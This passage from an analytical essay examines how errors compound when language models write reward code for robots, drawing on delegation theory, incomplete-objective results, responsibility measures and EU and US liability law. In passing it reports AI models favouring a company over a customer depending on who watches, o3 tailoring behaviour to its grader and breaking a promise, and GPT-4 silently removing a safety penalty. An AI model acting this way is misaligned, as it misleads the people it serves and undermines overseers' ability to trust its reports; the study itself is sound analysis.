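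Asking which repair works does not help much either. A better description stopped the engine use, but it would have been unnecessary if the policy had asked what "ability" meant or inferred it as most people would. In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long points out that the description is also the harder of the two to repair in practice. Hoang could try 41 wordings and see which ones worked, whereas someone giving a model a real task has to know beforehand that the wording will work.

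## Delegation in firms and governments compared

A manager who gives an instruction to a human employee can't be sure beforehand that the wording will work either. Economists and political scientists have long studied what happens when instructions pass through several people, and two of their best-known models treat the problem as multiplication.

### Intentions lost between layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked what limits the size of a firm. In a large firm, the person at the top reaches the shop floor only through layers of managers. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and assumed the same fraction, a, at every layer. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handovers, so the fraction that survives to the bottom is

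a^(n − 1)

If each subordinate satisfies 90% of what the layer above intended, 81% of the original intention survives two handovers and 72.9% survives three. The route from intention to description to reward code to policy also has three handovers, so at 90% each it would lose a little over a quarter of what the person wanted.

The idea drew on experiments by Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a text or a drawing along a line. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of these experiments. In one case, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Bartlett noted that participants could be quite satisfied with their own copies.

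Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives, and that it is worse when they don't. A language model with no aims of its own could therefore still lose part of a task description when turning it into reward code.

The formula also assumes that no layer repairs an earlier layer's mistakes, but a layer can often do so by using knowledge beyond the instructions it receives. A typist who knows English will correct a misspelled word, and the language model similarly filled a gap in the manager's task description when it added an unrequested collision penalty to the delivery robot's reward. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn find the assumption reasonable. They argue that if 10% of the instructions reach a middle manager garbled, it would be odd for those to reach the worker correctly. They reject a rival model by Marris and Mueller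 because it implies that a copy can be more faithful than the original.

A more serious problem is that multiplying fractions between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number, so the worst outcome for the person at the top of Williamson's firm is getting almost nothing they wanted. The manager of the reckless delivery robot gets −1, which is worse than having no robot.

The model is still useful for deciding how finely to divide the work. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. Managers with smaller teams can spend more time on each person, which should raise the fraction satisfied at each handover. But the deeper firm has three handovers instead of two, so if the fraction is 90% with teams of ten, it must be above 93.2% with teams of five for the deeper firm to do better. ARPG, the pipeline that gave each language-model instance one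 narrow job, involved a similar trade-off and beat a single model that did everything.

### Approvals that all have to come through

In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) described a US Economic Development Administration programme in Oakland. They found it "amazing that federal programs work at all", as the subtitle puts it, because a programme needs many approvals and the chance of getting them all is the product of the separate chances.

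Suppose a programme needs 70 approvals. If each has a 99% chance, the programme has a 49% chance of going ahead. That falls to 2.8% if each approval has a 95% chance, and to about one in six million at 80%. The calculation assumes that every refusal is final and that the decisions are independent, so one office's approval does not make the next office more likely to agree.

Bowen replied in 1982 that officials can ask again and that decisions influence one another. Some invented variations on the 80% case show how much this matters:

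| How the 70 approvals work | Chance of getting them all |
|---|---|
| One request to each office, all independent | 1 in 6 million |
| Up to three independent requests to each office | 57% |
| Offices decide in ten groups, with one decision per group | 11% |
| Each approval halves the next office's chance of refusing | 65% |

Alexander (2008) concludes in *Improbable Implementation* that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that its model fits only one special case of implementation. The paradox is therefore weak evidence that long chains usually fail, but it does show what one would need to know about a chain before multiplying its probabilities.

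A language model can easily try again, but retrying helps only if someone can tell that the last attempt failed. An official can tell whether an office has approved a request, and an engineer can tell whether a program has crashed. When reward code fails to account for near-collisions, no similar signal tells anyone to ask the model for another version.

When two stages must both be right, it helps if they tend to succeed or fail together. If each is right 80% of the time, both are right 64% of the time when they are independent, and 80% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. But a check is less useful if it tends to fail when the thing it checks fails. This is a risk in LEARN-Opt, where the same language model writes the reward code and the functions that judge it.

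ARPG's product rule doesn't assume independence, because its second factor is conditional on the first. But like any product of success rates, it counts only the cases where every stage is right. It leaves out cases where errors in the description and the code cancel, which can still produce a good policy.

### Is anyone in the chain an agent?

Agency theory, which Jensen and Meckling set out for firms in 1976, assumes that the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. A principal can deal with an honest misunderstanding by explaining the task better, but that doesn't help much if the agent would rather do something else.

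In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue that language models are agents in this sense. Developers train a model on the judgments of a small group of people, 40 contractors in the case of GPT-3.5, and then release it to millions of users. Some users will have different values from that group, so Phelps and Ranson consider conflict unavoidable.

They tested the idea with a simulated shopping assistant. In one scenario, the customer had $50,000 to spend on a vehicle and strongly preferred an electric one. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. The researchers instructed the model to act in the customer's best interests, but also to represent Shell Oil and maximise its profits. They varied whether the customer, the company, both or neither would see the model's explanation for its choice.

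The models sometimes overrode the customer's preference, depending on the model, its settings and who would see the explanation. GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in audience than GPT-4, which was more rigid. In a control scenario, the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film, and the models consistently chose a romantic comedy instead.

Both models are now several generations old. More importantly for reward design, the conflict in the Shell scenario came from the prompt. The experiment shows that a model told to serve two parties may favour one of them. A model given only a description of a cube to lift has no second party in its prompt, although its developer's training could still affect what it writes.

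The observed errors in reward writing mostly look like mistranslation. A fuller prompt fixed Haiku's invalid action numbers, for example. The salesperson in Phelps and Ranson's example, by contrast, would rather work fewer hours. A clearer job description wouldn't change that preference, so the company pays a bonus.

But a search can go against the person's wishes even if the language model translates the task description without bias. Eureka's search tends to discard a safety term that lowers the fitness score, much as an employee on commission might neglect safety.

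The policy fits the description of an agent better. Training selects it to score well, whatever the person wanted, so its behavior can conflict with the person's wishes as persistently as an employee's private interest would. There is also a gap in knowledge, because nobody can tell what the policy will do by reading its weights. The policy that ran past the coin even pursued a goal that wasn't in the reward code.

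The comparison is weakest at the start of training. The salesperson wants free time before the company offers anything, and the bonus has to outweigh that wish. A randomly initialised robot policy has no such wish for the reward to overcome. The reward shapes what the policy does, so any conflict usually comes from the reward or the training conditions. The equivalent of a better bonus is better reward code, and writing good reward code was the original problem.

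Language models trained with reinforcement learning are a closer match, because they start training with extensive knowledge and can use the task description. For example, the late version of o3 responded far more to beliefs about what its grader preferred than to beliefs about what OpenAI's leadership preferred.

It seems reasonable, then, to treat the reward writer mainly as a translator, and to treat the policy as an agent when predicting what it will do. Treating the policy as an agent doesn't require it to have experiences or resent its instructions.

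### Contracts with gaps

Human principals manage to delegate even though no contract can specify what should happen in every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists some of the reasons economists and legal scholars have given for this, including unintended errors, the cost of thinking through and drafting terms, and the difficulty of enforcing them. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, because designers make mistakes, some valuable things are hard to measure, and engineering time is expensive.

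Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield drew this comparison in 2019. When people delegate to other people, shared norms and courts fill many of the gaps in the instructions. A human courier told to "deliver fast" already knows not to run into people in the corridor. If a dispute arises, a court can ask what the parties would reasonably have meant.

Shared norms fill gaps in contracts, but a learning algorithm has no comparable step for filling gaps in reward code. It adjusts the policy to earn whatever total the code computes, so anything the code leaves out has no effect on the reward. The gaps therefore need filling before training. The language model could fill them, and it is well placed to do so because its training text includes a vast amount about how people expect one another to behave.

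The evidence for this is mixed. In DrEureka's small comparison, GPT-4 included the terms that kept the robot on its feet only when the description contained a safety instruction. The newer models in ARPG mostly handled a vague description of humanoid walking, but they may have been recalling a standard version of the task.

Custom can fill a gap in the instructions only where people already agree on what to do. Almost everyone would agree that a delivery robot should avoid people, and in the invented office building the exact penalty for hitting them mattered little as long as it was high enough. A language model with an ordinary sense of how much people mind being hit by robots could probably set a high enough penalty.

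When the health worker asks to favour "low-income" women, however, no shared norm sets where low income begins in that programme or how many calls better-off women should give up. A human colleague would probably ask. If a language model picks a cut-off without telling the health worker, the cut-off may be sensible, but the health worker won't know there was a choice to make.

### How much an incomplete objective can cost

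Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what happens if the gaps are never filled. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can go. The person can end up much worse off, even though the robot has no interests apart from the objective.

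If the process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and so improve its objective, which means the process would not have converged.

In one example, a designer builds a system that recommends content online. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the system's objective.

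Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and nothing can go below zero. The total value is 18. As the system raises revenue and engagement together and lowers the other two, the total reaches its highest possible value, 20, when all four are at 5. The system continues because its objective is still rising, and it finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

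The loss in this example stops at zero diversity and zero well-being. To get an arbitrarily large loss, the theorem needs two conditions:

- For any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going too far in any direction leads somewhere impossible or somewhere the person would dislike.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

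If the first condition holds, then for any level of value, however low, optimising any incomplete objective will end at or below that level when the second condition also holds. The objective must be continuous and must increase with each attribute it mentions. A better optimisation algorithm doesn't help, because the result is about where the optimisation ends up.

A simple case has two attributes, speed x and safety y, with x + y at most 0. Let the person's value be

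−e^(−x) − e^(−y)

so that a shortage of either one hurts more and more. With both at 0, the value is −2. A robot that cares only about speed buys each extra unit with a unit of safety. The value is −3.1 at a speed of 1, −20.1 at 3 and −148.4 at 5. If safety can't fall below −3, the damage stops at −20.1, and if it has no floor, neither does the value.

The first condition depends on the person's preferences as well as on the resources. If the value were simply x + y, the robot could trade safety for speed forever without making the person worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the condition fails, the guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete objective. Real tasks may also have omitted attributes that don't compete with the stated ones, and training often stops well short of the optimum. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the loss for any particular robot.

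### Why revising the objective helps

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out, so that every gain it makes is a real gain. But someone then has to identify or protect a large and unknown set of attributes, which is hard for the same reason that listing them in the objective was.

The other is to let the person change the objective at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a badly behaved robot could destroy a great deal of something the objective doesn't mention for a tiny gain before the first review. The only safe choice against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which doesn't waste resources and reduces unmentioned attributes only to increase mentioned ones.

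The person should then mention the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The paper calls this quantity sensitivity, and for attribute i it is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is the person's value, C measures the use of resources and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. If the objective covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the robot moves resources from things the person cares about less to things the person cares about more. For small enough changes, a higher score must then mean a better result.

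In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' incomplete objective is the right one at first. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and the designers should stop the system. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more, so continuing to optimize the same objective does harm.

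The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often the person reviews it. The person must also be able to see what happens to the attributes the objective omits, and the robot must not interfere with the revisions. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes fixed, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly having it trade off the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities.

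A refinement loop in simulation has the advantage over this model that the person can throw away a bad policy and start again. A loop with human feedback also fits the idea of revision quite well. In Ma and colleagues' humanoid experiment, the person objected to the robot's low torso, although the original request did not mention torso height.

In Eureka's automatic search, GPT-4 rewrites the reward code every round, but the fitness score stays the same, so the search still optimises a fixed objective. If that score omits something important, revising the code only helps the search find policies that score higher without it. The person would have to revise the score too to correct the omission.

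## Who is responsible for the final behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot takes a corner too fast and breaks a visitor's wrist. The manager had typed "deliver fast", the reward code counted deliveries and nothing else, and training had produced the reckless policy. The candidates for responsibility are:

- the manager, who described the task without mentioning collisions
- the engineer, who read the reward code and accepted it
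- the company that employs them both, which put the robot into busy corridors without a trial
- the provider of the language model that wrote the code
- the language model or the policy itself

Asking who is responsible for an injury can mean asking who caused it, who deserves blame, or who has to pay. The answers can differ. A driver who does nothing wrong can still injure a child who runs into the road. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury caused by a faulty part, even if no inspector could have spotted the fault.

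### How much each error mattered

The usual test for a cause is whether the injury would have happened without it. The test breaks down when two errors are present and either would have been enough, because removing one leaves the other. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a definition that avoids this problem. An error is a cause if the injury would depend on it after some set of changes to the other facts. (Further conditions rule out spurious causes.) If k is the smallest number of changes needed, the error's degree of responsibility is

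1/(k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1, because switching any one of them changes the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a single vote could decide the election, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

In the robot example, suppose that only the reckless policy would have hit the visitor and that any one of four parties could have prevented the collision. The manager could have mentioned collisions in the task description, the language model could have added a collision penalty without being asked, the engineer could have added one after reading the code, and the company could have run a trial. None of them did, so each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1. Because the degrees add up to 4 rather than 1, they can't be treated as shares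 of a whole.

Degrees below 1 appear when errors duplicate each other. In the worked example, the manager's true ratio of collision penalty to delivery reward was 3, and the reckless policy won whenever the ratio in the code fell below about 0.89. Two pairs of errors produce the same accident:

| Manager divides the ratio by | Code divides the ratio by | Resulting ratio | Degree for each error |
|---|---|---|---|
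| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 0.16 | 1/2 |

The two moderate errors in the first row each get full responsibility because neither is large enough to cause the accident alone, so correcting either one would have prevented it. The two gross errors in the second row each get half, because either is large enough to cause the accident alone and correcting only one would have changed nothing.

Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it seems odd to halve someone's responsibility because a colleague was careless too. Chockler and Halpern note that American injury law often follows the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

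Chockler and Halpern also consider giving larger errors larger weights. They imagine a porch that can hold 999 pounds, on which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage and another dumps 100. They hold each person responsible to degree 1/2 and propose weights to shift more of the responsibility to the first. But in the case they describe, the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so their definition gives both people a degree of 1, with or without weights. If the porch were so weak that either load alone would have broken it, the weights would have the intended effect, giving the first person 0.9 and the second 0.1.

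Another weakness is that the measure uses only the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which the first and third are jointly responsible for the outcome, and so are the second and third. The measure assigns each player 1/2, although the third belongs to both groups.

The same thing could happen with reward code. Suppose a collision penalty would have been added only if somebody had proposed one and the engineer had read the proposals. The manager and the language model proposed nothing, and the engineer read nothing. The engineer could have prevented the accident with the help of either of the others, but those two could not have prevented it without the engineer. The paper's alternative builds on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint result. To calculate it, suppose the parties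 join a group one at a time, and count how often each party's arrival makes prevention possible across every possible order. The engineer's arrival does so in four of the six orders and each of the others' in one, so the ordinary Shapley value gives the engineer 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. These numbers do add up to 1. For both rows of the table above, the same method would give half each.

### What each party could have known

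Chockler and Halpern define a party's blame as its degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it thought possible before it acted. They illustrate the difference between blame and responsibility with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

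The probabilities in this version of the robot example are invented. When writing the description, the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody further along will deal with collisions. The engineer sees that the code has no collision penalty, but thinks there is only a 25% chance that the company will skip the trial. The company skips it, thinking there is a 5% chance that the code lacks a penalty. Each party's blame equals its own percentage, because its omission leads to an injury only if the others fail as well. None of the three has much blame, because each relied on the others.

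The figures change if we ask what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. In the office building, an hour's trial would have produced about five near-collisions, and the company's blame is close to 1 relative to that evidence. The engineer's blame is also close to 1 if the engineer ought to have asked whether anyone had planned a trial. The manager is harder to judge, because it isn't obvious how much someone who has never trained a robot should know about what a learning algorithm does with two words.

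The provider's blame depends on how we describe the outcome. When it released the model, it could not have foreseen an injury to this visitor, so it bears almost no blame for that. But if a million people use the model to write reward code, the provider could well have foreseen that somebody would be injured. It could also have read the published evidence that language models leave out safety terms when nobody asks for them, as GPT-4 did for the robot that fell on its face. This is a reason to measure how often a model does this and to warn users, but it hardly makes the provider mainly to blame for an injury in one building.

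The task description didn't mention the visitor, just as a request to favour low-income mothers in India doesn't mention the educated women it moves down the call list. A person typing a request can't be expected to think of everyone it might affect. The tool's designers are better placed to do this because they decide which groups the simulation report covers. If the report leaves out a group, the designers seem to bear most of the blame for any loss to that group. If the report shows the loss and the health worker approves the program anyway, more of the blame shifts to the health worker.

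The blame for the missing penalty changes again when it is judged after an injury. The calculations so far assumed that only the reckless policy could hurt anyone, but the brisk policy also has a near-collision every two hours. Suppose injuries are proportional to near-collisions, and the reckless robot would hit everyone the brisk one would have hit. Of every ten people the reckless robot injures, one would then have been injured anyway, so the blame for the missing penalty is 0.9 if there is no other error. Chockler and Halpern do a similar calculation for a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold that costs $300, the farmer's blame is 1/3 and the farmer is charged $100. By the same reasoning, if an injury costs $10,000, the charge for the missing penalty would be $9,000.

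### Errors that others corrected or uncovered

Cancellation makes responsibility depend partly on luck. Suppose managers in two buildings both type "deliver fast". In the first building, the language model adds an unrequested penalty of 1 per near-collision, and training produces the brisk policy. In the second, the model adds nothing, and the reckless robot injures a visitor. The first manager's responsibility is 0, because no one is injured, and the second's is 1. Their blame is equal if they had the same beliefs, since blame doesn't depend on what happened afterwards.

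A month later, a reviewer in the first building deletes the penalty because nobody requested it. Training now produces the reckless policy, and a visitor gets hurt there too. The deletion has a responsibility of 1, and the responsibility of the first manager's earlier omission rises from 0 to 1, although the manager has done nothing new. The reviewer's blame depends on how likely it seemed that the description was incomplete. A reviewer could easily guess that a manager would want a robot to avoid people, so a careful reviewer would have asked before deleting the penalty.

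The measure also scores a repair that falls slightly short the same as no repair. An unrequested penalty of 0.8 still leads to the reckless policy and a penalty of 1 doesn't, so the weak penalty has a responsibility of 1, as if the language model had added none. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions and say that moral questions require both. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

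When one error masks another, fixing the first can count as a cause of harm. Suppose an engineer fixes the pickup bug from the worked example, turning the useless but safe shuffling robot into the reckless one. If that robot injures someone, the fix has a responsibility of 1, because without it the robot would still be shuffling, and whoever introduced the bug has a responsibility of 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since people more readily call an abnormal event a cause. Fixing a bug is normal and leaving out collisions is a lapse, so the refinement would presumably rank the omission above the fix as a cause.

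The engineer may still deserve blame for what happened after the repair. Deliveries rose sharply to well above what a careful robot can manage, which was a reason to check how the robot was driving before letting it near people.

Assigning responsibility requires a record of who changed what. In Ma and colleagues' humanoid experiment, GPT-4 removed a posture penalty without reporting it while fixing something else. If that had led to an injury months later, an investigator with only the final code could not have told whether the penalty had been removed or had never been written.

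### Whether learning machines leave a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the traditional practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible fails for machines that learn. Neither can predict, even in principle, what such a machine will do, so nobody can fairly hold them morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the claim as a matter of degree, in that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Robert Sparrow as another philosopher who accepts the gap, and gives the example of a self-driving car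 that hits someone.

In Chockler and Halpern's terms, a gap would be an injury for which several parties have a high degree of responsibility while everyone's blame is close to zero, even judged by what they should have known. The visitor's broken wrist doesn't fit this definition. Anyone who knew the four policies could have predicted that a reward for deliveries alone would favour the reckless one, even though nobody could have predicted that the robot would hit this person at this corner. In practice nobody has a list of the policies beforehand, but a trial would have served the same purpose.

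Matthias's argument is stronger when the description and the code are both right, as they were in CoinRun. Suppose the reward includes the full collision penalty, but everyone in the training corridors walks upright, so the policy learns to avoid only upright figures. The robot then runs into a kneeling visitor.

Even then, the company could have known that the policy might have learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach, though not what, because Langosco and colleagues had described goal misgeneralisation in 2021. A speed limit in the robot's motors would have reduced the harm whatever the policy had learned. The company could also have its parcels carried by hand, even if society as a whole may not be able to give up learning machines. If it chooses a machine whose behaviour it can't predict, it knowingly takes a risk and can be blamed if it does so carelessly. A gap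 in responsibility remains only for injuries that happen despite reasonable precautions. Such injuries also happen without learning machines, and we often call them accidents.

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies the gap for a different reason. Holding someone responsible covers several practices, including judging their character, asking them to justify what they did and demanding that they put it right. If one of these has no suitable target, the others may still have one. After the accident with the kneeling visitor, the company can explain why it trained the robot as it did, pay the medical bills and retrain it. Someone who sides with Matthias can reply that the visitor may want someone to resent, and there is still nobody. The disagreement is then partly about whether responsibility requires a person who deserves blame, which facts about robots can't settle.

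### Too many people, or the wrong one

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that each official should answer for their own contribution, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion. He rejected the ideas that the person at the top answers for everything and that the group answers as a whole.

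This fits the robot case fairly well. The manager can say that it was only two words, the engineer that the code matched the description, and the company that it relied on its engineer. All of this is true, but having many contributors doesn't by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. If every omission was necessary for the outcome, each contributor has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether there were two or twenty. The number of people affects blame more, because in a larger group each person can more plausibly expect someone else to step in.

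Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and named three further barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Using a language model to write reward code makes it easier to blame the computer, because a computer did write the faulty program. But an engineer who accepts the program has made a decision about it, much like an editor who prints someone else's article.

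However, the person who formally took the decision may have had little chance of getting it right. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator gets the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technological system rather than a person.

An engineer who approves reward code could easily end up in this position. A search like Eureka's tests hundreds of reward programs, and the winner may look nothing like one an expert would write. If a company requires an engineer to sign off on the winner but allows only ten minutes and provides no trial results, the signature prevents little. If the trained policy then injures someone, the engineer's approval still has a responsibility of 1, because refusing would have prevented the injury. The engineer should get little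 blame, and the company should get much more, because it set up a check that it had reason to expect would fail. The same applies to an attendant who has to watch six robots at once with one emergency button.

Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone involved with the machine. For example, an engineer had control if they had a day to review five lines of code and noticed that none of them dealt with collisions.

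### What it would take to hold the model or the policy responsible

Degrees of responsibility apply to machines without difficulty. Chockler and Halpern use them to check software, where a single state of a program can have a degree of 1 for satisfying a specification. The robot's policy has a degree of 1 for the broken wrist in this sense, and so does a loose wheel if one contributed. To blame the policy, one would at least have to show that:

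- it could tell that its action might hurt somebody
- it could have acted differently because of that
- its choice expressed something like an attitude towards the person, and did not merely result from what training had rewarded
- blaming it makes sense as a way of addressing it, in the way that a person can accept or dispute blame

The delivery robot's policy almost certainly fails on all four. It turns observations into movements. It may detect people as obstacles, but its reward counted only deliveries, so the reward didn't teach it that hitting a person matters. Engineers can change its behaviour by retraining it, but retraining isn't punishment in any ordinary sense.

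A language model comes closer to having an attitude for which it could be held responsible. Its training text contains a great deal about people getting hurt, and it can probably explain why reward code for a corridor robot needs a collision penalty. The late version of o3 seems closer still, because its reasoning mentioned what its leadership wanted before it broke its promise. It is unclear whether any of this amounts to an attitude. Training produced the behaviour, but that may not excuse the model, since we don't usually excuse adults because their upbringing shaped them.

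Being responsible for the behaviour is separate from being able to pay compensation for it. A company can pay because it owns property and the law treats it as a person. A language model could pay only if the law let it own property, and in practice the money would come from whoever funded it.

Even if a language model met all four conditions and were given a degree of responsibility of 1, the manager, the engineer and the company would be no less responsible, because degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed amount.

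### Who pays under European product law

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that runs as an online service.

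A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The visitor therefore has to show that the robot was unsafe and that this caused the injury, but doesn't have to show whether the manager, the language model or the engineer made the mistake. This avoids most of the difficulties above. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect under certain conditions. It can also order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, most obviously the task description, the reward code and the training records.

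Who counts as the manufacturer depends on how the company got its robot. If it bought a trained robot, the maker is liable under the directive, and the company is liable only under other rules, such as ordinary negligence law. If it built and trained the robot for its own use, the company is the manufacturer. A company may also become the manufacturer if it buys a robot and substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. Retraining the robot on new reward code might well count as a substantial modification. That would be harder to argue if the maker sold the robot with a text box for customers to type a task, and the maker's software then wrote the reward code and retrained the robot, because typing "deliver fast" would be a foreseeable use of the product.

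One of the defences deals with a case roughly like Matthias's unpredictable machine. Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so what the company itself knew is irrelevant. The defence clearly doesn't cover a defect that an hour's trial would have revealed. The policy that ignores kneeling people would be less clear-cut, but the robot's maker would have to explain why nobody could have tested it with a kneeling person.

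If several businesses are liable for the same injury, the visitor can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the businesses divide the cost among themselves afterwards. Chockler and Halpern describe the same rule in American law. When two people break a $100 bottle and one of them can't pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other. A measure whose parts add up to 1, like the Shapley value, would be more useful for dividing the cost than for the visitor's claim. Contracts can also affect how the businesses divide the cost, but no contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

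### Is reward code a component or a design choice?

The provider of the language model would be liable under the directive if it had supplied a defective component. IAPP's summary describes a component as something tangible or intangible that is integrated into the product or interconnected with it. The policy's weights clearly qualify because they are on the robot. It is less clear that the reward code does, because it ran only on the company's computers during training, and deleting it now would not change how the robot drives.

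The directive doesn't mention reward functions, and no court has yet had occasion to rule on one under it. But reward code seems better read as a design choice, comparable to the calculation an engineer uses to decide how thick a beam should be. If the calculation is wrong, the beam is defective and its manufacturer pays, but the calculation is not itself a component of the building. The directive's introduction also excludes information from the definition of a product and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the original proposal's reasoning that software can cause damage "through its execution". Reward code does execute, but it had finished executing before the robot met the visitor.

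On this reading, the robot's manufacturer is responsible to the visitor for everything that went wrong in the description, the code and the training. The language model's provider is not responsible to the visitor, although the manufacturer might try to recover some of what it pays the visitor under its contract with the provider.

The answer could change in at least two situations. First, some robots might continue to learn after delivery, with the reward code on board or on a server that the robot needs. The code would then be integrated into the product or interconnected with it, and whoever supplied it could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. That supplier would have a defence if the defect came from the instructions it had received, which could matter a good deal if those instructions were "deliver fast". Second, a language model might steer the robot directly. Its provider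 would be much more exposed to liability, unless the model was free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which the directive excludes.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who build and use AI systems but doesn't give the visitor compensation. A business that supplies tools, services, components or processes used in a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act's introduction lists model training among the purposes of such tools and services, so a commercial service that writes reward code could fall under this rule even if it supplied no component of the robot. The provider must also document the system's main design choices, including what it is "designed to optimise for". This fits the view of reward code as a design choice, and an investigator could check the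 documentation for the missing penalty.

Users of high-risk systems have duties too. They must follow the instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. The authority requirement partly addresses Elish's concern, because a person who can't stop the robot wouldn't satisfy it.

A delivery robot isn't automatically high-risk, though, and the high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* examined the new product rules alongside a draft of a separate directive on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew its proposal for that directive in 2025.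 For claims based on carelessness, the visitor still depends on national law.

### Proposals in the United States

No US federal law specifically covers this chain, but several proposals would affect it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, treats the liability of developers and deployers separately. Its definition of a deployer includes a developer that operates an AI system for its own commercial use. Under the bill, a company that trained a robot for use in its own corridors could be liable in both roles.

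The more recent SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, not law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026, and a release carried by Targeted News Service announced the text of the draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

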